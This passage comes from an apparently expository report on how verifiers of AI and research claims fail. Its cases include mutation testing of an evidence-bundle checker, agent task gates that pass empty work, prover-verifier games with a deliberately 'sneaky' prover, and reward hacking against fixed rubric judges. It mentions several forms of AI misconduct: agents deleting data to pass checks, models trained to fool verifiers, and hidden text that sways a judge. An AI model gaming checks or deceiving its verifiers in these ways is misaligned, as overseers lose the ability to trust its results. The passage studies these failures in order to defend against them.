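Hill adopted D'Erme's fix and searched the repaired verifier for the same kind of fault. He found four more:

1. The verifier compared headline values only if the bundle stored them as numbers. It never compared a number stored as text.
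2. Nothing required every evidence file to have a check. When a check was missing, the verifier accepted a headline number if the same value appeared anywhere among the quantities it had recomputed.
3. Nothing rejected an unknown severity label in a security test. The verifier gave such cases a weight of zero.
4. The verifier compared certain identifying stamps, such as the fingerprint of the set of tasks, only if the evidence contained them. It rejected a wrong stamp but passed a missing one, and still reported that the stamps agreed.

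The third fault could turn a bad result into a perfect one. The vulnerability score is the weight of the failed cases divided by the weight of all cases. In Hill's example, four cases weigh 8, 8, 4 and 2. The program under test fails one case of weight 8 and the case of weight 2, so its score is 10/22, or about 0.45. If the verifier doesn't recognise the labels on the two failed cases, the score becomes 0/12, or zero.

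Hill's written specification allowed two of these faults. It let non-numeric values "pass through" and gave unknown severities a weight of zero, so a reviewer who compared the code with the specification would have found that they matched.

### Deleting the refusals one at a time

Four faults found by hand don't show how much of a verifier is untested. To measure that, Hill used *mutation testing*, in which a tester deliberately breaks a program to see whether its tests fail. His verifier refuses a bundle by adding a reason, such as a hash mismatch, to a list of failures. He counted 112 statements that do this and deleted each one in turn, restoring it before deleting the next. A deletion counted as caught if any of these happened:

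- one of the verifier's ordinary tests failed
- the verifier stopped accepting a known valid bundle
- the verifier stopped refusing one of 16 bundles that Hill had tampered with.

The tests caught 37 of the 112 deletions, a score of 0.330. A later edit could have removed any one of the other 75 refusals without any test failing.

Hill had made the 16 tampered bundles to show that the verifier could refuse, but on their own they caught only 10 deletions. Deleting a refusal statement from the verifier lets a bundle through only if no other statement would refuse it. Each bundle can therefore expose at most one deletion, so the 16 bundles could never have caught more than 16. A collection with one bundle for each imagined attack will miss more deletions as the verifier gains refusal statements.

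A refusal whose deletion goes uncaught isn't necessarily faulty. It may work but lack a test, or no bundle may be able to trigger it, though Hill eventually found only a handful of that kind. The measurement did point towards real problems, since three of his four faults bypassed refusals of kinds that appeared among the 75.

### Fixing bugs and testing refusals

Hill fixed the four faults, added a tampered bundle for each and measured again. He then wrote 75 tests, one for each refusal that had gone untested in the first measurement.

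| Stage | Deletions caught | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the four fixes | 37 of 112 | 0.330 |
| After the four fixes | 39 of 119 | 0.328 |
| After the 75 tests | 112 of 119 | 0.941 |
| Later version of the verifier | 143 of 143 | 1.000 |

The fixes closed four holes in the verifier, but the tests still covered 37 of the original 112 refusals. The fixes also added seven refusals, and the tests covered only two of those. People usually respond to an audit by fixing what the auditor found and adding a test for each bug, but here that provided no new evidence about the rest of the verifier.

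The jump to 0.941 is less impressive than it looks. As Hill acknowledges, a test designed to fail when a particular refusal is removed is bound to raise a score that counts such failures. Writing 75 tests is also far more work than fixing four bugs. The later falls in the score are more informative. The score dropped from 1.000 to 0.972 when support for a new type of bundle added 12 refusals. New refusals tend to be added without tests, so Hill now runs the measurement automatically and requires a score of at least 0.99.

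An even earlier perfect score was false. In Hill's first measurement after the four fixes, the tests appeared to catch all 119 deletions, but two tests were already failing before he deleted anything. The measuring program therefore counted every deletion as caught, so its own passes were vacuous. It now stops unless every test passes on the unaltered verifier.

The genuine 1.000 doesn't make the verifier sound either. D'Erme later showed that it accepts a bundle, and reports it as self-contained, even when a link to a file elsewhere on the computer replaces an evidence file. Nobody had written a refusal for that case, so there was none to delete. In the bundle that Hill uses as his valid example, one series of results has declared accuracies of 0.66 and 0.9, but its recorded failures imply lower figures, and no check compares the two.

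These numbers describe one system, whose author also wrote the tests, chose the measurement and supplied every bundle in the registry. They don't measure how many refusals go untested in other people's verifiers. Readers don't have to trust the author as much about the faults themselves, because the code and the false bundles are public and anyone can run them.

### The same fault in other verifiers

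Cosign, a widely used security tool that signs and verifies software containers, had a closely related bug. A container packages software with everything needed to run it. It can carry *attestations*, which are signed statements about such things as its components or known vulnerabilities, and a user can ask cosign to verify an attestation of a particular type. According to NIST's *CVE-2022-35929 Detail*, published in August 2022, versions before 1.10.1 could report success when the container had no attestation of that type, as long as it had a validly signed attestation of another type.

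In the record's example, a container had a vulnerability attestation but no list of components in the SPDX format. A request for cosign to verify the SPDX attestation still succeeded. Cosign had checked a real signature, but it belonged to a different statement. In the report's terms, this is both a failure of binding and a vacuous pass.

Hardware engineers met a similar problem decades ago. If they try to prove that a chip eventually acknowledges every request, but their model of the chip's surroundings never sends one, the property is true whether or not the chip would acknowledge a request. Hill cites Ilan Beer and colleagues, who wrote in 2001 that in first verification runs at IBM, typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

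That figure comes from industrial experience with first attempts, so it isn't an error rate for finished designs. The cause also differs from Hill's, because the IBM checkers did evaluate the formula. It was true for an uninteresting reason, much like the Lean theorems whose assumptions contradict each other. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) describes an automatic way to detect contradictory assumptions when proving programs correct, which makes some of these cases easier to find.

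### The citation checker that missed an invented case

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, give an example closer to the court filings in Charlotin's database. They built a catalogue of 69 tasks for AI agents, each with a "gate", a separate verifier that decides whether the agent has finished. One gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It worked like this:

1. Read a reference file of known reporters, the published series in which court decisions appear.
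2. Build a search pattern from the reporters' abbreviations.
3. Find every citation in the document that fits the pattern.
4. Check each of those citations against the reference file.

The gate passed a document citing an invented case, *Smith v. Jones*, 500 F.3d 100. "F.3d" is the Federal Reporter, Third Series, a very common source of American appeals decisions, but it wasn't in the reference file. The search pattern therefore skipped the citation, and the gate found no invalid citations because it had nothing to check. The audit of AI survey papers had failed in much the same way when it extracted no citations from 16 of them.

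Another gate checked a set of accounts by testing whether debits equalled credits and whether every transaction had a category. An agent could pass both tests by deleting every transaction. The instructions prohibited deletions, but the gate didn't check for them. Bhardwaj and colleagues fixed this by recording the original transactions' identifiers and requiring all of them to be present at the end.

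Bhardwaj and colleagues' general remedy is to make a gate confirm that something exists before testing its properties. That works for the accounts, but requiring at least one citation wouldn't fix the legal gate. A brief with one real citation from a known reporter and one invented citation from an unknown reporter would still pass. The gate would have to find everything that looks like a citation and accept the brief only after resolving each one. Because the reference data is incomplete, they prefer gates to reject only what it contradicts. This prevents false rejections, but for a court filing, "unknown" would be a safer verdict than a pass.

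The paper's catalogue lists 47 gate defects, all in code that had passed review. The paper describes every one as a check that passed because the thing it was meant to check was missing. Its breakdown gives 34 wrong acceptances, 14 of which remained after a partial fix, 11 rejections that gates misreported as a failure to run, and two cases where a gate rejected good work. The description can't be right for every defect, because a gate that wrongly rejects work hasn't passed it.

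### Evidence that a verifier can refuse

Hill argues that we haven't observed a gate working until we have observed it failing, so the practical rule is to ask to see what a verifier has refused before trusting what it accepts.

The simplest way to test a verifier is to submit no work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tried this on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents mainly by comparing the final state of a database with the expected one. In some tasks the right response is to deny a refund, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer benchmark, includes the same test, and its do-nothing agent passed none of 397 tasks. This shows that its grader rejected empty work on those tasks, but it may still accept incorrect work.

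A verifier also has to refuse a bundle for the right reason. If the version of Hill's code that he measured is downloaded to a Windows computer with the usual settings, the line endings in the text files change and their hashes no longer match. The verifier still refuses all 20 tampered bundles in that version, so a test that checks only the verdict passes. But it refuses 14 of them because of the hash mismatch, not for the reason each bundle was meant to trigger. Testing a valid bundle exposes the problem, because the verifier refuses that too.

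The bad examples used to test a verifier also need to change over time. After repairing their gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 damaged pieces of work, and the gates accepted none. Most of those examples were made by erasing an entire file or replacing it with filler. The researchers then tested the same gates on a new kind of damage that kept a document's structure but removed its contents. The gates accepted 14 of 60 examples, or 23.3%. Three of the 14 were legal or privacy documents with every required heading but no text underneath. The team had already fixed that fault in a fourth gate but hadn't checked similar gates for it.

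Testing a verifier before using it matters most when it supplies training rewards. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) added realistic bugs to verifiers for mathematics, code and tool use and found that simple search and learning methods could exploit them to earn high rewards with few correct answers. The paper recommends fuzzing a verifier before training starts and reporting how many wrong answers it accepts.

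## When the verifier is another language model

Hill could test his verifier's refusals one at a time because each was an explicit rule. No such rule can settle whether a medical answer is clear and complete, or whether an argument supports its conclusion. Developers sometimes use a measurable stand-in. One gate that Bhardwaj and colleagues built counts a document as readable if its sentences average no more than 25 words. Anyone can repeat that check, but a page of short, nonsensical sentences would pass it. When there is no good stand-in and human reviewers are too slow or expensive, developers often use a language model as the judge.

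A model judge can assess almost anything, but it may make the same mistakes as the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, more strongly for accurate models and models from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a result from one leaderboard, where two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Some questions may just have one very tempting wrong answer, but a judge that chooses it will still miss the generator's mistake.

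### Prover-Verifier Deliberation

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested a system in which one model defends an answer and another questions it. They call it Prover-Verifier Deliberation (PVD), "prover" being their word for the generator. It works as follows:

1. The generator answers a multiple-choice question. It adds a one-sentence reason, three to five separate sub-claims and a short explanation.
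2. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the sub-claim that looks weakest.
3. If challenged, the generator defends that sub-claim and may change its answer.
4. The second and third steps repeat until the verifier accepts or rejects. If it hasn't decided after 12 turns, the system rejects the answer.

PVD treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the generator never changed it. The other answers can go to a stronger model or a person.

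In one example, the question is how to design a quick test for a retrovirus, a virus whose genes are made of RNA. The generator picks the option of copying the RNA into DNA before reading it. The verifier objects that some modern machines read RNA directly. The generator replies that this isn't the standard method "under current regulatory norms", and the verifier accepts. The answer is correct, and the verifier's objection removed an overstatement. But neither model looked up a regulation, so the verifier accepted the answer based on a new, unchecked claim.

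The verifier is supposed to accept when every sub-claim is specific, verifiable and consistent with the others. A sub-claim counts as verifiable if somebody could check it, even if nobody has. Suppose both models believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The generator could claim that Australia's parliament meets in the capital, that the capital is Sydney, and that parliament therefore meets in Sydney. These sub-claims are specific, easy to look up and consistent, so the verifier would accept a false answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that shared errors leave no contradiction to detect if they are internally consistent.

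The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Sedoc and colleagues also used 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder test. In the table, "accepted" means accepted without a change of answer.

| Generator and verifier | Test | Share accepted | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
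| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

On GPQA, Haiku's acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right. On HLE, the answers it accepted were right less often than those it didn't accept. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that acceptance helped identify right answers. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenges what it partly understands and accepts what it can't evaluate at all.

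A simpler method did better on GPQA. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each question eight times and kept only the unanimous answers. They kept 72% of the answers, and 91.5% of those were right. PVD needs fewer model calls, about three per question instead of eight, but its results vary between runs. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports a run with the same two Claude models in which Haiku accepted only 55% of the answers, and 93.5% of those were right.

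Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers on purpose. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 (6%), and 18 of 198 (9%) when Sonnet also knew the verifier was a smaller model and had instructions to keep its defence convincing. In the ordinary run, Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes (15%). The sample is small, and honest mistakes probably fall on harder questions. Still, the higher rate is what one would expect if a verifier has most trouble with errors it would make itself.

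### Training a model to be checkable

PVD uses existing models without training them, whereas a *prover-verifier game* trains a generator to produce answers that a weaker verifier can check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with small neural networks. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier outputs yes, even when the correct answer is no.

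In one of their tasks, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it.

Anil and colleagues proved that the game has the intended solution if the verifier commits to its method before it sees the question and before the prover chooses a strategy. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send an uninformative message, because the verifier could use any informative message to spot the cases where the answer is no.

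*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives formal definitions for problems with many possible answers. Let *π*(*x*) be the prover's solution to problem *x*, and let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for a solution *z*.

- Completeness: for every *x*, if *π*(*x*) is correct, then *v*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every *x* and every solution *z* with a wrong answer, *v*(*x*, *z*) = 0.

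A solution is correct if its final answer matches the answer key. Soundness has to hold for every wrong solution, including one written to fool the verifier. Trained networks don't fully meet either condition, so experiments measure how close they come.

In the best-known experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

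They then trained the models in rounds. In each round, a small verifier first learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones. A much larger model then trained in two roles, earning rewards for solutions that the verifier scored highly. Those solutions had to be correct when it was the "helpful" prover and wrong when it was the "sneaky" prover. The next round's verifier trained on solutions from all the earlier provers, including wrong ones that earlier verifiers had scored highly.

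As the rounds progressed, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and people got faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. They got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method worked with verifiers that had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict a similar model's mistakes more easily, but they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

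This training requires an answer key, because the rewards in both roles depend on whether the answer is right. The key steers the verifier toward correct judgments during training, but the verifier has no key when it judges a new problem.

The helpful prover, trained to write checkable solutions, was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee put the accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

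Their "decoupled" game splits the prover in two to try to avoid this loss. A *solver* trains only to get the right answer. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers, as in the original game.

The solver was right on 57.0% of 1,024 test problems, and its translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A prover trained in the ordinary game was right on only 22.3%. The translator therefore preserved the solver's accuracy, but copying the solver's text unchanged would have done the same. This result doesn't show whether the translated solutions are easier to check, which is what matters, and Kim and Lee didn't test that with people. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

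The size of the tax in this experiment is also uncertain. The solver and translator were based on Llama 2, a small model from 2023. The ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low score.

### Training against a judge that stays the same

In these games, each new verifier learns from the solutions that fooled earlier ones. When developers train a model on a rubric, the judge usually stays the same throughout, so the model can keep exploiting any weakness it finds. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose medical results appeared earlier, measured this in science too. The model they trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, earned the following reward for each answer:

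*R* = (*w*₁*g*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *w* is the weight of a requirement, and *g* is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. Before training, the researchers compared the decisions of five possible judges with the majority vote of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Judge | Agreement with panel (medicine / science) | Requirements wrongly passed (medicine / science) |
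|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% / 93.0% | 4.4% / 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 4.8% / 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% / 90.8% | 5.0% / 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | 10.3% / 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% / 67.5% | 37.1% / 31.0% |

They trained the model against only two of these judges, and GPT-OSS-120B was far harder to exploit than GPT-4o-mini. In science, the whole panel rejected between 19% and 28% of the requirements that the model had newly learned to pass under GPT-OSS-120B. Under GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 63% to 75%. GPT-5 agreed with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-120B did, but this experiment didn't test whether it would also be harder to exploit.

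As with Dolan-Gavitt's validators, an error rate measured at the start does little to predict how reliable a judge will remain. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, but nothing in the reward from GPT-4o-mini indicated that training should stop.

Even the stronger judge didn't guarantee better answers. In the medical run with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

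The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead. The model raised its score by writing longer answers with more claims, some of them false. A better judge can't fix this, because the original judge was already applying the rubric correctly.

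The panel also consists of language models, so it may miss errors it shares with the training judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) get around this by deliberately giving a judge a known bias so they can see when a model starts to exploit it. To make rubrics harder to exploit, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some requirements at random at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

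### Joining a judge to a mechanical gate

A developer can use a model judge without letting it approve anything on its own. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a combined gate that accepts work only if a mechanical gate and a judge both accept it. Let α be the share of defective work that a gate accepts, and β the share of good work that it rejects. They prove that

α(combined) ≤ α(mechanical) and β(combined) ≥ β(mechanical)

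Defective work can pass the combined gate only if it passes the mechanical one, so adding the judge can't cause new false acceptances. Good work that the mechanical gate rejects also stays rejected. This proof doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy, so it holds even if somebody hides text in the work that persuades the judge to approve it.

Suppose a mechanical gate accepts 5 of 100 defective documents and 98 of 100 good ones, and a document must pass both this gate and the judge. If the judge rejects three of the five defective documents, two get through. If it approves everything, all five do. If it wrongly rejects 10 of the 98 good documents, the combined gate accepts 88. If the gates were instead combined with "or", so that passing either one was enough, a judge that approves everything would let in all 100 defective documents. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software therefore allows gates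 to be combined only with "and".

The theorem applies to a fixed set of work, but an agent usually tries again after a rejection. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a good first draft, and the second draft contains an error that both gates miss. Without the judge, the system would have accepted the good draft. Adding a judge can therefore cause a false acceptance over a whole run, even though it can't cause one for any single draft. Even without a judge, every retry gives defective work another chance to be accepted, as with repeated claims of security flaws.

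The theorem is also least useful where developers most need a judge. Suppose the mechanical gate checks that a report has all its headings, and the judge checks that the conclusions follow from the evidence. Almost every badly argued report will have all its headings, so α for the mechanical gate is close to 100% and the theorem sets no useful limit. Sauron divides the work in a similar way, with code fetching the cited passage and an isolated checker interpreting it. A judge can add protection when the mechanical gate has a flaw. A judge that noticed unfinished proofs, for example, could have caught the false passes from Lean's `apply?` bug.

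### Multiplying the evidence from repeated challenges

Zhang and colleagues work out how many successful checks justify accepting a claim. Their verifier keeps an evidence value that starts at 1. If a false claim has a probability of at most *q* of passing a check, each pass multiplies the value by 1/*q*. The verifier accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. It rejects the claim if any check fails or if it runs out of rounds first. Zhang and colleagues prove that the verifier then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the generator does.

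One example is a claim that the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, is *C*. Freivalds' check tests this without multiplying *A* by *B*. The verifier picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones, computes *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, and compares them. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ for at least half of the possible lists, so *q* is 1/2.

For instance, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the generator gives the last number as 51. The lists (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss the error because they multiply the column containing it by zero. The error shows up with (0, 1), which gives (22, 50) for *A*(*Br*) and (22, 51) for *Cr*, and also with (1, 1).

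With δ at 5%, the evidence value must reach 20. Successive passes raise it to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the verifier accepts after the fifth pass. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance, about 3.1%, of passing all five.

People make mistakes when they carry out checks, so Zhang and colleagues adjust *q*. If a person performs a check correctly with probability *c*, the adjusted limit is

*q*′ = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

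When *c* is 90%, *q*′ is 0.55. Five passes raise the value to only 19.9, so the verifier needs a sixth. Extra checks give better protection against false claims but make a true one more likely to fail. A correct product must now pass six checks by a fallible verifier, so the guaranteed chance of accepting it is only 0.9⁶, or 53%, even if the generator always responds properly.

The method also needs checks that are likely to expose an error. Another of their examples is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If one requirement fails, a random check finds it only 1% of the time. Even if the verifier never made a mistake, it would need 299 passes, while checking all 100 requirements once would show whether any of them fails.

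The checks don't have to be independent for the theorem to hold. But the limit *q* must hold for every false claim, and after every possible earlier exchange. In the matrix example it does, because the generator has already committed to *C* and can't predict the next random list. For a model judge, researchers usually know only an average error rate, and the same average can hide very different risks:

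| How a judge treats false claims | Average chance of passing one check | Average chance of passing five |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 50% chance of passing, every time | 50% | 3.1% |
| Half pass 90% of the time, half pass 10% | 50% | 29.5% |
| Half always pass, half never do | 50% | 50% |

Using 50% as *q* would give an evidence value of 32 after five passes in all three cases, but only the first case justifies that value. In the last case, the judge has a blind spot, so asking it again provides no new evidence.

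An average acceptance rate can be unreliable. On HLE, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's false first answers and only 25% of the true ones. On GPQA it accepted 15% of the false ones, and using that rate as *q* would make two passes seem enough to accept a claim. Zhang and colleagues say that PVD's acceptance rates don't count as values of δ, because its verifier runs no prescribed checks. Under their rules, a question with no proven limit on false passes is only a request for clarification and leaves the evidence value unchanged, so an answer that passes 12 rounds of PVD still has an evidence value of 1.

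Asking another copy of the same model may not help much either. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite their own related study, in which two copies of one model worked on a task in sequence. When either failed, both failed 90% of the time. Using a different model reduced this overlap, but changing only the vendor did not. The figure may not apply to judges, since the copies were doing the work rather than judging it, but it is a good reason not to count approvals from copies of the same model as independent.

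## Consistency and truth across the cases

When a model approves the work of a copy of itself, the two may agree only because they make the same mistakes. Every other system described so far has a milder form of this problem, because its verifier compares a claim with something else and a false claim can pass. The systems differ in what the claim must agree with and who supplies it.

### The cases side by side

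| Case | Evidence | What acceptance establishes | What it assumes | Who controls the evidence | Who controls the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean theorem with a fixed statement | Formal proof | The statement follows from the permitted axioms | Sound logic, a sound kernel, a safe sandbox | The prover writes it and the kernel rechecks it | Whoever writes the challenge file |
| Lean theorem that the prover also stated | Formal proof | The prover's own statement follows from the axioms | All of the above, and a faithful translation | The prover, with the same recheck | The prover |
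| Security flaw | An input that triggers it | The program fails on this input | The real program, a working sanitizer, a failure that normal use can reach | The generator writes the input and the verifier's machine produces the crash | The maintainers' security policy |
| Research run in EviBound | Run record | A finished run with the named files exists | Honest logging | The research agent | The research agent, subject to approval |
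| Agent's task graded by Sauron | Final files and log | The cited sources support the mark | An accurate log and a model that reads it correctly | The agent's own actions produce it | The writer of the rubric |
| Citation | Published source | The source exists, or contains the words, or supports the sentence | A correct source | The publisher, though the generator picks the source | The generator, who writes the sentence |
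| Tagged number | Data record | The number matches the record under a rule | A correct and relevant record | The data provider, though the generator picks the record | Whoever sets the matching rule |
| Hill's bundle | Files and hashes | The headline numbers match the files | Genuine files, and checks that really ran | The issuer | Hill's format, though the issuer lists the checks |
| Model judge in Prover-Verifier Deliberation | The generator's replies | A second model found no decisive objection | Models that don't share the error | The generator | The system's designers |

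The last two columns matter most. A prover that states its own theorem controls both the proof and what the proof has to show. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes this problem in a project where coding agents spent six weeks translating CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, into Lean. The first audit of the whole translation found 1,091 propositions reduced to "True", which Lean can prove in one step. Fixing the definitions took several more rounds of review and repair.

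### What makes evidence checkable

Good evidence in these cases tends to meet five conditions:

1. The verifier can locate it.
2. The verifier can rerun or recompute it.
3. It bears on the exact claim.
4. The generator can't write it freely.
5. It would probably be missing if the claim were false.

Chen's sample log entry fails the first condition, because its "localhost" address is no use to anyone else.

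Recomputing only helps if it gives the same answer on every computer. An early version of Hill's verifier didn't specify a text encoding, so the same files passed on one computer and failed on another with a different default. Some results also depend on files that no longer exist. *A Computational Verification of the Markov Uniqueness Conjecture for z ≤ 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰* (2026) tests a conjecture about whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² + *z*² = 3*xyz*. It gives separate instructions for checking the saved data and for rerunning the computation, because the temporary screening files are gone.

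*ProofVMM* gives an example of evidence that doesn't bear on the claim. A contribution to Prove2Me, a platform for Lean proofs, came with 21 theorems that the kernel had accepted. None of them was a step in a proof of the platform's target theorem, which remained open. Anyone who judged the contribution by its number of accepted theorems would have been misled.

EviBound's run records fail the fourth condition because an agent can log an accuracy it never measured. The condition isn't needed for a Lean proof, though. The prover writes every character of the proof, but this does no harm because the kernel checks each step itself. Letting the generator write the evidence is dangerous when the verifier treats that evidence as a record of something that happened elsewhere and doesn't rerun it.

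Sedoc and colleagues' Prover-Verifier Deliberation lacks the last condition, since two models that share an error can produce acceptable sub-claims as easily as two that are correct. The 1,091 propositions are an even clearer case. Anyone can find a proof of "True", rerun it and match it to its statement, but the proof would exist whether or not the compiler worked.

This condition matters most, because the other four help mainly by making it harder to produce evidence for a false claim.

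### The argument from identical evidence

The reasoning behind that condition has four steps:

1. A verifier's verdict depends only on what it reads.
2. Sometimes the verifier would read the same thing whether the claim was true or false.
3. In those cases, the verdict is the same either way.
4. So an acceptance supports the truth of a claim only as far as a false claim would have produced different evidence.

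The first premise is true almost by definition, provided that "reads" covers everything that reaches the verifier, including web pages it fetches and programs it runs. If the verifier makes random choices, what it reads determines the probability of each verdict rather than the verdict itself. The second premise is a matter of fact, and its importance varies from case to case. For example, Solatorio's display program would read the same two matching numbers whether growth was 6.59% or was 5.69% and somebody had mistyped it as 6.59%. The program would have to read something else to catch the error, because comparing the two numbers more carefully wouldn't help.

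A *likelihood ratio* measures how much an acceptance is worth:

LR = P(accept | the claim is true) / P(accept | the claim is false)

Multiplying the odds that a claim was true before the check by this ratio gives the odds after an acceptance.

In Sanayei and colleagues' test with planted faults, Sauron passed 98% of the clean runs and missed 3% of the faults, so its ratio is 0.98 / 0.03, or about 33. If 70% of an agent's claims are true, roughly the share of met requirements in their main test, the odds that a claim is true are 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1, before checking. After Sauron accepts the claim, they are about 76 to 1, a probability of 98.7%. If true claims were as rare as real flaws are among an agent's suspicions, most accepted claims would be false, even with the same ratio.

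The figure of 33 is an average over 13 kinds of fault. For actions moved out of order, detections exceeded false alarms by only 69 percentage points. If the false-alarm rate were 2%, Sauron would have missed 29% of these faults, and the ratio would be about 3.4. For a fault that leaves the files and the log exactly as a correct run would, the ratio is 1, so a claim with a 70% chance of being true still has a 70% chance after it passes.

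### A language that separates support from truth

He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, build this limit into a language for scientific claims, called Lara. An author, human or AI, writes a program that declares each claim, the evidence for it, the steps between them and any known objections. The checker then gives each claim one of four statuses:

- *justified*, if at least one complete argument for it survives every objection
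- *defeated*, if it has complete arguments but objections overturn all of them
- *contested*, if no argument for it wins but at least one is deadlocked with an objection
- *gap*, if it has no complete argument at all.

In the main example, a new method scores 0.74 on a test and the old one scores 0.71. The claim that 0.71 is less than 0.74 is justified because a small program checks the arithmetic. To justify the claim that the new method improves accuracy, its author must answer three questions under the rules in force, about random assignment, sample size and whether the effect holds on other data. In one version of the example, the last question has no answer, so the claim is a gap. In another, the author answers it but also declares an objection, based on an experiment in which the effect vanished when the data changed, so the claim is defeated.

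The method is equally good in both versions. Only the declared record has changed, and the status follows the record.

He and Liu write that the checker doesn't establish that a claim is true, that the evidence is accurate, that the rules suit the subject, or that the formal version of a claim means the same as the English one. Fixing bugs in the checker wouldn't remove any of these limits. They proved most of the language's guarantees in about 117,000 lines of Lean, but those proofs don't show whether somebody measured the 0.74 correctly. An argument can succeed with no measurements behind it, because the language accepts premises that its author labels as assumptions.

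The report still has an advantage over an ordinary paper because it shows whether a claim that falls short lacks support or had support that an objection overturned. A reader therefore knows where to look.

### Agreement on a wrong equation

*The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (Oikonomou and Raonic, 2026) measures how much a verdict can depend on what the verifier reads. The task is to find the equation behind some simulated data, for example on a substance that drifts along a line while it spreads out. The verifier tries all 92 combinations of one to three terms from a library of eight, which includes drift and diffusion. It returns the best combination if that fits well, "outside library" if even the best one fits badly, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

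It reads a summary of the data instead of fitting the equations to the data directly. A program produces the summary by multiplying the data by wave-like test functions and adding up the results over time. The agent may choose any of twelve summaries, which use 7, 13 or 25 points in time and two to five test functions. It can't change anything else, including the data, the library, the verifier and the verifier's thresholds.

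A score rewards the choice. Any definite verdict earns 10 points. Naming an equation can earn up to 1 more, while rejecting the library can earn up to 4 more, depending on the misfit of the best equation:

bonus for rejecting = misfit / 0.20 − 1

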